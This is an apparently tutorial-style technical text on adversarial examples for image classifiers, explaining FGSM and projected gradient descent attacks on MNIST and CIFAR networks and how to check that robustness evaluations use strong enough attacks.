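The example has four pixels, and each has to move a quarter of the way from black to white. With more pixels, smaller movements can have the same effect, and Goodfellow and colleagues built their explanation of adversarial examples on this. If a linear score has $n$ weights with an average absolute value of $m$, then $\lVert w\rVert_1 = mn$, and the step changes the score by

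$$\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_1 = \varepsilon m n$$

If every pixel fed to a linear model shifts by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the model's activation rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights and $n$ is the number of pixels. This increase grows with $n$, although no pixel moves by more than $\varepsilon$. For a 784-pixel MNIST image and a budget of 0.25, it is $196m$. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" concluded that a simple linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, and that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. Earlier speculation had blamed extreme non-linearity.

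Clipping removes part of the perturbation on digits. Ismalej and colleagues measured what was left after clipping and found that, at a budget of 32/255 (about 0.125), FGSM changed each image by an average $L_1$ total of 55.8. Moving all 784 pixels by the full budget would give 98.4, so about 57% of the possible change remained.

Tanay and Griffin (2016) raise a more basic objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. The clean image's score is also a sum over $n$ pixels, so it can grow with $n$ as fast as the attack's effect on the score, leaving their ratio unchanged. They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and training a linear classifier (a support vector machine) at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make them misclassify 99% of the test digits, an attack along the gradient needed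 an $L_2$ size of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The root mean square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 by 100 image is random noise, and the right half is solid black or solid white. The classifier learns to ignore the noise and weight the right half evenly. To reach the boundary between the classes, an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, and a person would also place that image between the classes. So a linear score over 10,000 dimensions is not sufficient to produce adversarial examples.

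I think the objection succeeds against the claim that dimension alone is enough, but it leaves most of the mechanism standing. Before clipping, an $L_\infty$ attack on a two-class linear model succeeds exactly when

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_1 > |w\cdot x + b|$$

The terms on the left all have the same sign. Those in the clean score have mixed signs and partly cancel, to a degree that depends on the data and the training. Enlarging an image by interpolation scales up both sides together, because the new pixels nearly copy their neighbours. Enlargement is therefore a good test of the effect of resolution but a weaker test of the effect of adding new features.

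*Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) changes one side of the inequality while keeping the other nearly fixed. It starts from a logistic regression that tells 3s from 7s and adds weight along a direction in which real digits hardly vary, such as the outer pixels that are never lit. Scores on clean images barely change, so all the models perform the same on them, but the models become more vulnerable as the added weight grows, even though the number of pixels stays at 784.

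### The 2014 experiments on digits

Goodfellow and colleagues began with the simplest case, a logistic regression trained only on 3s and 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean digits and 99% of them after an FGSM step of 0.25. Its gradient always points along the same weight vector, so the attack adds one fixed pattern to every 3 and subtracts it from every 7. They then used the same budget on classifiers for all ten digits:

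| Classifier | Error under FGSM, $\varepsilon=0.25$ |
|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | 99.9% |
| Generative model (a deep Boltzmann machine) | 97.5% |
| Ensemble of twelve maxout networks | 91.1% |
| Single maxout network | 89.4% |
| Shallow radial basis function (RBF) network | 55.4% |

A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so a maxout network is piecewise linear. Its average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%, against 79.3% for the softmax classifier. The generative model misclassified only 0.88% of clean images but was still vulnerable to the attack, which counts against the idea that learning what digits look like is enough for protection. Averaging twelve networks did not help much either, since the ensemble misclassified 87.9% of the adversarial images even when the attack used the gradient of just one network.

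An RBF unit responds strongly only to images near a stored centre, so it is far from linear. The RBF network had an average confidence of 1.2% on its mistakes, and Goodfellow and colleagues took this as support for their explanation. The low confidence is good evidence, but the lower error rate is harder to interpret because FGSM assumes a linear loss and will do worse on a less linear model whether or not adversarial examples exist near its inputs.

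More direct evidence of linearity comes from tracking the class scores as the perturbation grows. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* varied $\varepsilon$ for one image of a 4 and plotted the maxout network's ten scores. The scores were visibly piecewise linear, and the same wrong answers held over wide ranges of $\varepsilon$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* later checked the straight path from an image to its adversarial example, using the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. The target class's score was mostly linear along this path, with a correlation above 0.9.

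### Random noise of the same size

Suppose each pixel independently moves by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ with equal probability. The change in a linear score then has mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$. If all weights have the same size $m$, the standard deviation is $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, while FGSM changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The ratio is $\sqrt{n}$, or 28 for an MNIST image, and it is smaller when the weights differ in size.

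Random noise and FGSM differ little with only four pixels. In the example above, noise typically moves the score by 0.97 and FGSM by 1.75, both before clipping, and 3 of the 16 possible sign patterns would push the score above zero. With 784 pixels, a random pattern has almost no chance of matching the gradient's signs at enough pixels to do the same. Clipping complicates the comparison a little because noise can then only brighten a black background, so it no longer averages out to zero.

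Random noise is equally inefficient for training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network on images with random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$ and another on images with changes drawn uniformly from $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$. FGSM still caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, respectively, close to the 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

### Labels, targets and scaling

The standard formula uses the true label. An attacker who does not know it can use the classifier's prediction instead, which gives the same step whenever the prediction is right. When the prediction is wrong, moving away from it may correct the mistake.

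*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) recommends using the predicted label rather than the true label for evaluation, because a network trained on FGSM images can learn to recognise the simple pattern that the true label produces. The paper calls this label leaking. The effect on digits was small, with at most 79 leaked labels in 10,000 test images on the adversarially trained MNIST network from 2014.

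For a targeted attack towards a wrong digit $t$, the step goes down the gradient of that digit's loss:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

Kurakin and colleagues chose $t$ either at random or as the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. Targeting the least likely class produces a more drastic error. An untargeted attack on photographs, by contrast, may only confuse two similar breeds of dog (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*).

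The attacker can also drop the sign function and add a multiple of the raw gradient. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) omits the sign function from its formula for FGSM, and copying that formula literally would give a much weaker attack. When a network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9986, the loss gradient with respect to its scores is at most 0.0014 in any entry, and the pixel gradient shrinks accordingly. According to Maini and colleagues, the reason for using steepest steps is that gradients at the original images are usually too small to make efficient progress.

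Normalising the gradient solves that problem, but the choice of normalisation matters a good deal. Ismalej and colleagues compared three one-step attacks on small MNIST networks trained on 1,000 images, with a clean accuracy of 89.3%. At their largest budgets, the undefended networks gave these averages:

| Step before clipping | Budget | $L_2$ size after clipping | Largest pixel change after clipping | Accuracy |
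|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$ | 0.125 | 2.63 | 0.125 | 3.8% |
| $\varepsilon\,g/\lVert g\rVert_2$ | 2 | 1.50 | 0.269 | 9.2% |
| $\varepsilon\,g/\lVert g\rVert_\infty$ | 0.125 | 0.64 | 0.114 | 51.4% |

Dividing the gradient by its largest absolute entry, $\lVert g\rVert_\infty$, keeps the perturbation within the $L_\infty$ ball, but only the pixel with the largest gradient changes by the full budget. The perturbation's $L_2$ norm is a quarter of that of FGSM. Describing the 51.4% accuracy as accuracy "under an $L_\infty$ attack" would therefore make these networks look far more robust than they are. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that tests with equal values of $\varepsilon$ are not equally difficult.

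### When one step is enough

For a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the true worst case. With labels $y=\pm1$, the loss on an image is $\log(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x+b)})$. This is a curved function, but it depends on the pixels only through the score and always rises as the score moves towards the wrong class. The perturbation that moves the score furthest is therefore also the one that raises the loss most, and the worst loss, ignoring the pixel range, is

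$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\,\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 - y(w\cdot x+b)}\big)$$

The step is still optimal after clipping, because each pixel moves as far as it can in the direction that raises the score. In the four-pixel example, no perturbation within the budget could have raised the score above 0.25.

With ten classes, the one-step attack is no longer exact, even for a model without hidden layers. The gradient mixes the templates of all the rival digits, and the sign of that mixture may not be the best direction towards any one of them. An attacker can still determine whether any allowed perturbation changes the prediction by trying nine separate steps, one for each rival $i$, along $\operatorname{sign}(w_i-w_y)$.

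In a network with hidden layers, the gradient changes as the image changes, because units switch on and off. Suppose the loss changes by $\delta-4\delta^2$ when one pixel moves by $\delta$. The slope at the start is 1, so FGSM brightens the pixel by the whole budget. But the loss peaks at $\delta=0.125$ and returns to its starting value at $\delta=0.25$. With a budget of 0.3, the attack would lower the loss by 0.06. FGSM can't correct for this because it computes the gradient only once.

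*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) states that a one-step attack is strong only while the gradient at the clean image is correlated with the gradient at the attacked image. In networks trained on one-step attacks, this correlation disappears at smaller budgets. Wiyatno and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to move the image a short distance in a random direction, compute the gradient there, and use the rest of the budget for the FGSM step.

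The overshoot is visible in Kurakin and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A one-step attack towards the least likely class cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 78.4% to 30.8% with a budget of 2/255. Accuracy fell to 27.2% at 4/255 and 8/255, then rose slightly to 29.5% at 16/255.

The small digit networks of Ismalej and colleagues show no such plateau. Their accuracy under FGSM fell with every increase in the budget, from 85.5% at 2/255 to 3.8% at 32/255. A better attack could lower accuracy by at most another 3.8 points at 32/255, but it could lower it much further at 8/255, where FGSM left accuracy at 66.1%.

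## The iterated attack: projected gradient descent

FGSM computes one gradient, at the clean image, and changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, computing a new gradient at each one and projecting the image back into the norm ball whenever it leaves. PGD is called "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as descending the negative loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, called PGD the most popular white-box attack of the time.

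### The algorithm line by line

The attacker chooses a budget $\varepsilon$, a step size $\alpha$, a number of steps and a number of random starts. With an $L_\infty$ budget, the attack on an image $x$ with label $y$ runs as follows:

1. Store the clean image as the best result so far.
2. Draw a random perturbation $\delta$, with each entry between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and clip $x+\delta$ to the range from 0 to 1.
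3. Compute the gradient at the current image, $g=\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$.
4. Move every pixel by $\alpha$ along the sign of its gradient: $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$.
5. Project $\delta$ onto the ball, which here means clipping each entry to $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$.
6. Clip $x+\delta$ to the range from 0 to 1.
7. Run the classifier on the new image. If the answer is wrong, return the image and stop. Otherwise, store the image if its loss is the highest so far.
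8. Repeat lines 3 to 7 for the chosen number of steps.
9. Go back to line 2 and draw a new start. After the last start, return the stored image.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, set out much the same procedure. Lines 3 to 6 make up a single update, in which $\Pi$ stands for the projection onto the allowed images:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

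For another norm, the attacker replaces the sign in line 4 with that norm's steepest step and uses the matching projection in line 5.

On digits, the details of line 2 change the starting image. At a budget of 0.3, clipping resets every black pixel whose random change was negative, so half of the black pixels stay black and the average value of the originally black pixels rises to 0.075. *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Agrawal, de Alfaro and Helmbold, 2019) instead draws the start from the images that already satisfy both limits, so every black pixel gets a value between 0 and 0.3, and the average is 0.15.

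Line 7 prevents the attack from losing an adversarial example it has already found. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies the same check at every step of every start and counts an image as correctly classified only if no step produced an adversarial example.

### A two-pixel example

Take an image with two grey pixels, both at 0.5, and let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to them. Suppose the attack loss is

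$$L(a,b) = a + b - 6ab$$

and the classifier errs when this exceeds 0.3. The budget is 0.3 and the step size is 0.1. The pixels stay between 0.2 and 0.8, so line 6 never changes anything. The gradient is $(1-6b,\ 1-6a)$.

At the clean image the gradient is $(1, 1)$, so FGSM brightens both pixels by 0.3. The loss there is $0.6-0.54=0.06$, and the attack fails. Two runs of PGD from different starts give:

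| Step | From the clean image | Loss | From (0.2, 0.05) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0.2, 0.05) | 0.19 |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | (0.3, −0.05) | 0.34 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.16 | (0.3, −0.15) | 0.42 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | (0.3, −0.25) | 0.50 |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.16 | (0.3, −0.3) | 0.54 |

The run from the clean image oscillates. At $(0.2, 0.2)$ both gradient entries are $-0.2$, so the next step undoes the previous one. Without line 7, the result would depend on whether the number of steps was odd or even.

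The other run succeeds at its first step, and its later steps are in the table only to show where it leads. The second step would raise $a$ to 0.4, but the projection returns it to 0.3. The fourth would lower $b$ to −0.35, and the projection returns it to −0.3. The loss of 0.54 is the highest in the ball.

Rewriting the loss shows why the start matters so much:

$$L(a,b) = \tfrac16 - 6\,\big(a-\tfrac16\big)\big(b-\tfrac16\big)$$

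It rises above 1/6 only when one change is above 1/6 and the other is below. A run from the clean image keeps $a$ and $b$ equal because their gradients are equal, so no step size or number of steps could take it past 1/6. The linear approximation at the clean image doesn't identify the better corner either, because it predicts a gain of $0.3-0.3=0$ there.

A random start usually breaks the tie. With a step of 0.1, about 85% of uniformly random starts reach a corner with a loss of 0.54, and the other 15% end in the oscillation because $a$ and $b$ cross 1/6 at the same step. Two independent starts both fail about 2.4% of the time. Shrinking the step to 0.01 cuts the failure rate for a single start to under 2%, but some runs then need more than 80 steps to reach the corner.

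### The basic iterative method and the name PGD

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced the same loop in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, a year before the paper by Mądry and colleagues, and called it the "basic iterative method". It starts from the clean image and has no restarts, so it would fail in the two-pixel example. They attacked photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255, changed each value by 1 per step, and took the smaller of $\varepsilon+4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$ steps. They chose this number so that an image could reach the edge of the ball with a manageable amount of computation.

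Since then the two names have run together. Mądry and colleagues describe the earlier method as "essentially" projected gradient descent, and add the random starts in order to explore more of the ball. Croce and Hein credit both papers with "the PGD-attack" and allow either kind of start. Software adds to the confusion:

- Papernot and colleagues list the two attacks separately in their report on the CleverHans library, but its PGD has a switch for the random start. With the switch off and a single run, the two do the same thing.
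- *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes another library, implements the basic iterative method as $L_\infty$ PGD without a random start.
- Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, the code for their public contest, also make the random start an option in a settings file.

Agrawal and colleagues distinguish iterated FGSM from projected gradient descent. Their iterated FGSM starts from the clean image and takes $M$ steps of size $\varepsilon/M$, so no pixel can change by more than $\varepsilon$ and the method needs no projection onto the $L_\infty$ ball. A pixel changes by the full $\varepsilon$ only if its gradient has the same sign at all $M$ steps.

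An accuracy "under PGD" can therefore refer to an attack with or without the random start, and the name alone does not settle which.

### Steps and step size

Each pixel can move at most $\alpha$ times the number of steps. A pixel needs to move only $\varepsilon$ from the clean image to reach the edge of the ball, but it may need to move $2\varepsilon$ from a random start. This is because it can start on one face of the ball, and the worst perturbation may lie on the opposite face.

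Mądry and colleagues trained with 40 steps of 0.01, so a pixel could move at most 0.4, but a budget of 0.3 in each direction gives a mid-grey pixel a range 0.6 wide. If the best value lies at one end of that range, a third of random starts are too far away to reach it. Their longer test runs used 100 steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) set the number of steps to $2.5\,\varepsilon/\alpha$, which lets a pixel travel 0.75 at a budget of 0.3, whatever the step size.

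The shortfall doesn't matter for most digit pixels, because they are black or white. These pixels can move in only one direction, by at most 0.3, so 40 steps of 0.01 can cross their whole range. Only pixels between 0.1 and 0.9 have a range wider than 0.4, but these include the stroke edges, where a small change can push a pixel across a threshold.

The steps must at least add up to enough distance to cross the ball, but the attack may need more than that. The signs of the gradient may change several times on the way, as in the two-pixel example, and the distance a pixel moves before reversing is wasted. Large steps cross the ball quickly but overshoot, while small steps follow the loss more closely but can run out before the attack has moved far enough.

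A coarse step can make a network seem far more robust than it is. Shaeiri and colleagues trained an MNIST network at a budget of 0.5, and it scored 80% under the attack used in training, which had a step size of 0.05. At that budget an attack can turn every image the same uniform grey, which limits the true accuracy to about one in ten, so the training attack was far too weak. A step size of 0.01 with 1,000 steps cut the accuracy to 30%. Using the gradient itself instead of its sign, over 2,000 steps, cut it to between 14% and 20%, still above that limit. The same changes made no significant difference to the accuracy of a network they trained at 0.4, so a finer step does not always expose a weakness.

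A common default is to take fixed steps of about $\varepsilon/10$ using the sign of the gradient. Gowal and colleagues report that these settings were suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tested over the previous year. They usually began with Adam, an optimiser that scales each pixel's step using running averages of its past gradients. They set the step size to 0.1 and cut it tenfold halfway through the run and again at three quarters. They warn that these values also need tuning for each model. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* tunes the step size separately for each budget, because smaller budgets typically need smaller steps.

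### Letting the attack choose its step

Croce and Hein developed Auto-PGD to choose the step size automatically. They had observed that with a fixed step size, the loss stops rising after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and that extremely small steps did not give better results. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

Auto-PGD starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$, which is large enough to cross the ball at once. At set checkpoints it halves the step in either of two cases:

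- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the attack continues from the best image found so far. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps, and later ones follow at shorter intervals. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack thus explores widely at first and searches locally at the end, and a longer run explores for longer. Each update also carries over a quarter of the previous move as momentum. The user sets only the number of steps.

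Auto-PGD improves modestly on a well-chosen fixed step. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions on 43 networks trained for $L_\infty$ robustness, using the cross-entropy loss and the same number of iterations. Auto-PGD gave a lower accuracy than the best of the six on 32 networks. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD, against 54.84% under the fixed-step version that most often did best. Most of the exceptions were defences with misleading gradients, for which a constant step of $2\varepsilon$ worked best.

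The main benefit of an adaptive step is that nobody has to find the right fixed step for each new network. But the attack still depends on where it starts. In the two-pixel example, every step from the clean image would still change both pixels equally, whatever its size.

### Restarts

An attack with 20 restarts runs 20 times on the same image and needs to succeed only once. Gowal and colleagues give an even simpler example than the two-pixel one, a three-class linear classifier with a single input that the attacker can move left or right. Moving left eventually produces an error. Moving right also raises the loss, because a different wrong class gains on the correct one, but that class never overtakes it within the budget. An attack that starts in the right half of the range moves to the right end and fails, so the success rate is 50% with one random start and 75% with two.

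They then drew a million random linear classifiers of this kind. PGD with two starts found an error in 96.16% of the cases where one existed, and in 92.39% of those where only one wrong class was within reach.

The MultiTargeted attack aims each start at a different wrong class. On a linear classifier, this is as exact as trying one FGSM step per wrong class, but that guarantee doesn't extend to networks whose scores are nonlinear within the ball.

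When computation is limited, using more restarts leaves fewer steps for each one. Gowal and colleagues say the right balance is unclear. They suggest tuning the other settings with one start, then adding as many starts as the available computation allows. A result on colour photographs supports spending a large share of the computation on restarts. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), raising the number of steps to 100 reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluation with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts gave 52.9%, though it used only 1,000 of the test images.

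*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) argues that random starts are an inefficient way to get variety and that giving every image the same number of iterations is wasteful. Some images are misclassified after a few steps, while others are still classified correctly after thousands, so an evaluation with a fixed amount of computation should not divide it evenly among them. Both objections are about efficiency, since with unlimited computation, more starts and more steps can only help.

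### Cross-entropy or margin loss

The attacker wants a wrong answer, but "right or wrong" has no useful gradient, so the attack climbs a smoother quantity in its place. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss from training. The main alternative is the margin loss, the highest score of any wrong digit minus the score of the correct one:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

The margin loss is positive exactly when the classifier errs. Cross-entropy has no such fixed threshold, and its gradient can also become too small to use. When the network gives the correct digit a probability very close to 1, the factors $p_y-1$ and $p_i$ in the gradient are all close to 0, and the computer may round the whole gradient to exactly 0, as Croce and Hein point out. Taking the sign still gives a full step when the gradient is tiny, but if the gradient is 0, the pixel doesn't change. The margin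 loss doesn't use probabilities, so confidence alone does not shrink its gradient in this way.

Gowal and colleagues report that the two losses perform about equally well on most models. On the network from the MNIST contest, cross-entropy had a slight advantage. With 100 steps and one start, Madry and colleagues report accuracies of 92.52% for cross-entropy and 93.04% for the margin loss. With 50 restarts, the figures are 89.62% and 89.71%, so the choice of loss mattered far less than the restarts.

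### The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues

The network used for the best-known PGD results has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters. After each layer, a pooling step keeps the largest value in every two-by-two block. A fully connected layer of 1,024 units follows, and a final layer computes the ten scores.

Mądry and colleagues trained it on images attacked by PGD, with a budget of 0.3, 40 steps of 0.01 and a random start. They used one start per image, because each image comes up many times during training and gets a new start each time. The white-box results at the same budget were:

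| Attack | Steps | Starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| PGD, margin loss | 40 | 1 | 94.0% |
| PGD, margin loss with a high required margin | 40 | 1 | 93.9% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, targeted | 40 | 1 | 92.7% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

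Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 99.2% to 98.8% and raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.4% to 95.6%. But FGSM is a weak test of the adversarially trained network. The network misclassified 120 of the 10,000 clean images. FGSM added about 320 errors, while the strongest PGD attack added about 950.

Increasing the number of steps from 40 to 100 lowered accuracy by 1.4 points with one start and by 1.1 points with 20 starts. Increasing the number of starts from one to 20 lowered it by 2.8 points with 40 steps and by 2.5 points with 100 steps. The restarts also took much more computation, as the strongest attack needs up to 2,000 gradients per image, compared with 100 for a single 100-step run.

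Training on FGSM images does not give the same protection. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, networks trained this way had no robustness to PGD. One of their CIFAR-10 networks trained this way was 90.9% accurate under FGSM and 0.0% accurate under seven steps of PGD. They attributed such failures to label leaking.

They also tried to build the defence by hand, putting the trained network's features, such as its threshold filters, into another network without adversarial training. A simple PGD attack fooled this network on every test image, so the thresholds alone, at least in the form they tried, do not account for the 89.3%.

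For the public contest they trained another network in the same way, and its released weights show how far PGD can go with more computation:

| PGD settings on the contest network | Gradients per image, at most | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, one start | 100 | 92.52% |
| 100 steps, 50 starts | 5,000 | 89.62% |
| 100 steps, 50 starts, tuned by Gowal and colleagues | 5,000 | 89.03% |
| 1,000 steps, 1,800 starts, tuned by Gowal and colleagues | 1,800,000 | 88.21% |

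Tuning alone gained 0.6 points without adding computation per gradient, while the last 0.8 points took 360 times as many gradients. Gowal and colleagues attribute the need for so many restarts to the network's scores being far from linear near the test images, which causes runs from different starts to get stuck in different places.

### 100,000 restarts and a conjecture

The loss of a deep network can have many local maxima inside the ball, and PGD stops at whichever one it climbs. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in the ball for five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. They tested both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

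For each image and network, the runs' final losses formed a narrow cluster without outliers. These losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks. But the maxima were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90°. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The search also found adversarial perturbations that point against the gradient at the clean image, which FGSM cannot find because it always moves with that gradient.

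Mądry and colleagues concluded that if every run ends at a similar loss, other attacks that use only gradients of the loss can raise it little further than PGD does, so PGD is in effect a universal first-order attack. A network trained to withstand PGD would then withstand every other attack that relies on those gradients. They compared this to cryptography, where systems are designed to be secure against attackers with limited computing power rather than against all attackers.

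They conjecture that a gradient-based attacker "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD", but concede that isolated maxima with a much higher loss may exist.

The restart study supports the conjecture only in part. If more than about one in 33,000 random starts led to a better maximum, 100,000 starts would have had at least a 95% chance of finding it. That is strong evidence for the handful of images tested, but a 784-dimensional region can contain maxima that almost no random start leads to. The runs agreed with each other, but they all used PGD, and a different gradient method might end up elsewhere.

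Similar losses do not guarantee similar answers either, because a slightly higher loss can turn a correct answer into a wrong one on an image close to the classifier's decision boundary. In the 100-step attacks on MNIST, 20 starts produced errors on about 250 images that the single-start attack had left correctly classified, so the final loss must have differed between starts. The conjecture's premise also fails in the two-pixel example, where runs end near 0.16 or at 0.54 depending on the start.

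The conjecture also covers only attackers who follow the gradients of the loss. Croce and Hein later found more errors in the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with a random search that uses no gradients than with Auto-PGD.

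## Checking that the attack was strong enough

A successful attack produces an image that anyone can feed to the classifier to confirm the error, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the norm ball contains no adversarial example, because the attack may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy counts every failed attack as a correct answer, so it is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

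Several attacks together give a tighter bound on robustness than any one of them, if an image counts as robust only when it survives them all. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, attacked an undefended digit network with an $L_2$ budget of 1.5. The most effective attack reduced accuracy to 13%, and all the attacks combined reduced it to 8%, because different attacks worked on different images.

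*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) gives a checklist for evaluating defences but warns that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass every item, while the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, among the strongest defences then known, do not pass them all. The checks below can expose a weak attack but cannot show that an attack is strong.

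### More steps and more starts

The simplest check is to give the same attack more computation. If doubling the steps or adding random starts lowers accuracy noticeably, the original attack had not converged. A single 100-step run of PGD on the MNIST contest network fails this check, because using 50 random starts reduces accuracy by almost three more percentage points.

The search has to stop eventually, and Gowal and colleagues were still finding new errors on this network beyond 5,000 gradients per image. Someone who stopped at 50 starts would have correctly concluded that the network resists most $L_\infty$ attacks at 0.3, but could not have ranked it against another network whose accuracy differed by half a percentage point.

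A plateau can also mean that the attack is stuck, not that it is strong enough. In the earlier two-pixel example, the run that started from the clean image would have stayed stuck however many steps were added. The remaining checks therefore compare the attack with something other than a longer run of itself.

### PGD must beat FGSM

PGD can reach any image that FGSM can, given enough steps, and it computes the gradient more times. If the classifier's accuracy is higher under PGD than under FGSM, the likely causes are a programming error, steps that are too few or too small, or gradients that point the wrong way.

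*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a weak evaluation of a defence called SABRE. In the original evaluation, accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM. The evaluation also reported only 30% accuracy for adversarial training at a budget of 0.3, where the correct figure is above 90%, and it included no gradient-free attacks. Fixing one line of code was enough to break the defence.

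The reverse pattern, in which a network resists FGSM but fails under PGD, is typical of networks trained only on FGSM images with a large budget. On a purely black-and-white digit, an FGSM step of 0.3 leaves each black pixel at 0 or exactly 0.3, and each white one at 1 or exactly 0.7. At any moment in training, the network is therefore trained on just one corner of the ball around each image. Training can lower the loss by making the network robust, or by changing its gradient at the clean image so that the step lands on a harmless corner. FGSM overshoots the earlier one-pixel loss $\delta-4\delta^2$ in this way.

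Mądry and colleagues give the clearest figures for colour photographs from CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. Their wide network trained on FGSM images scored as follows:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| FGSM, using the network's own gradient | 95.1% |
| The same after a small random move | 95.0% |
| FGSM images made on an ordinarily trained network | 53.7% |
| PGD images made on an ordinarily trained network | 56.5% |
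| PGD, 7 steps, using the network's own gradient | 0.0% |

The network classified images attacked with its own gradient more accurately than clean ones, which is a sign of label leaking. It did far worse on FGSM images generated from a network with different weights, so the step size was adequate and the problem was the step's direction. Adding a random perturbation before the step made no real difference.

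When the perturbation budget is small, the loss is often close to linear across the norm ball, so FGSM finds nearly the same adversarial images as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train against.

### Accuracy must reach zero at a very large budget

With an $L_\infty$ budget of 1, the attacker can replace the digit with any other image, so a working attack should reduce accuracy to zero on any classifier that doesn't give every image the same label. On MNIST, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every digit into the same uniform grey image. The classifier gives that image only one label, so its true accuracy under attack is at most about one in ten. Accuracy should also never rise as the budget grows, since every perturbation allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.3.

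In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) attacked the MNIST network released by Mądry and colleagues, with a perturbation limit of 0.5. The basic iterative method reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, while FGSM reduced it only to 39%. Both attacks were run on the same network, so the 39% reflects only the weakness of FGSM.

The same limit casts doubt on another of their results. They took the images that had reduced the network's accuracy to 0% and gave them to a nearest neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image. It classified 78% correctly, and they concluded that nearest neighbour was substantially more robust than the network beyond 0.3. But 78% is far above what any classifier can achieve against a direct attack at 0.5. The images were made to fool the network, so the result shows how poorly the attack transfers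 to another model. When Schott and colleagues attacked a nearest neighbour classifier directly at 0.3, it kept only 22% accuracy, against 88% for the adversarially trained network.

### Attacks without gradients must not win

An attacker with the gradient has more information than one without it, so if the attacker without it does better, the gradient is probably misleading. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls successful black-box attacks alongside failed white-box attacks a strong indication of this.

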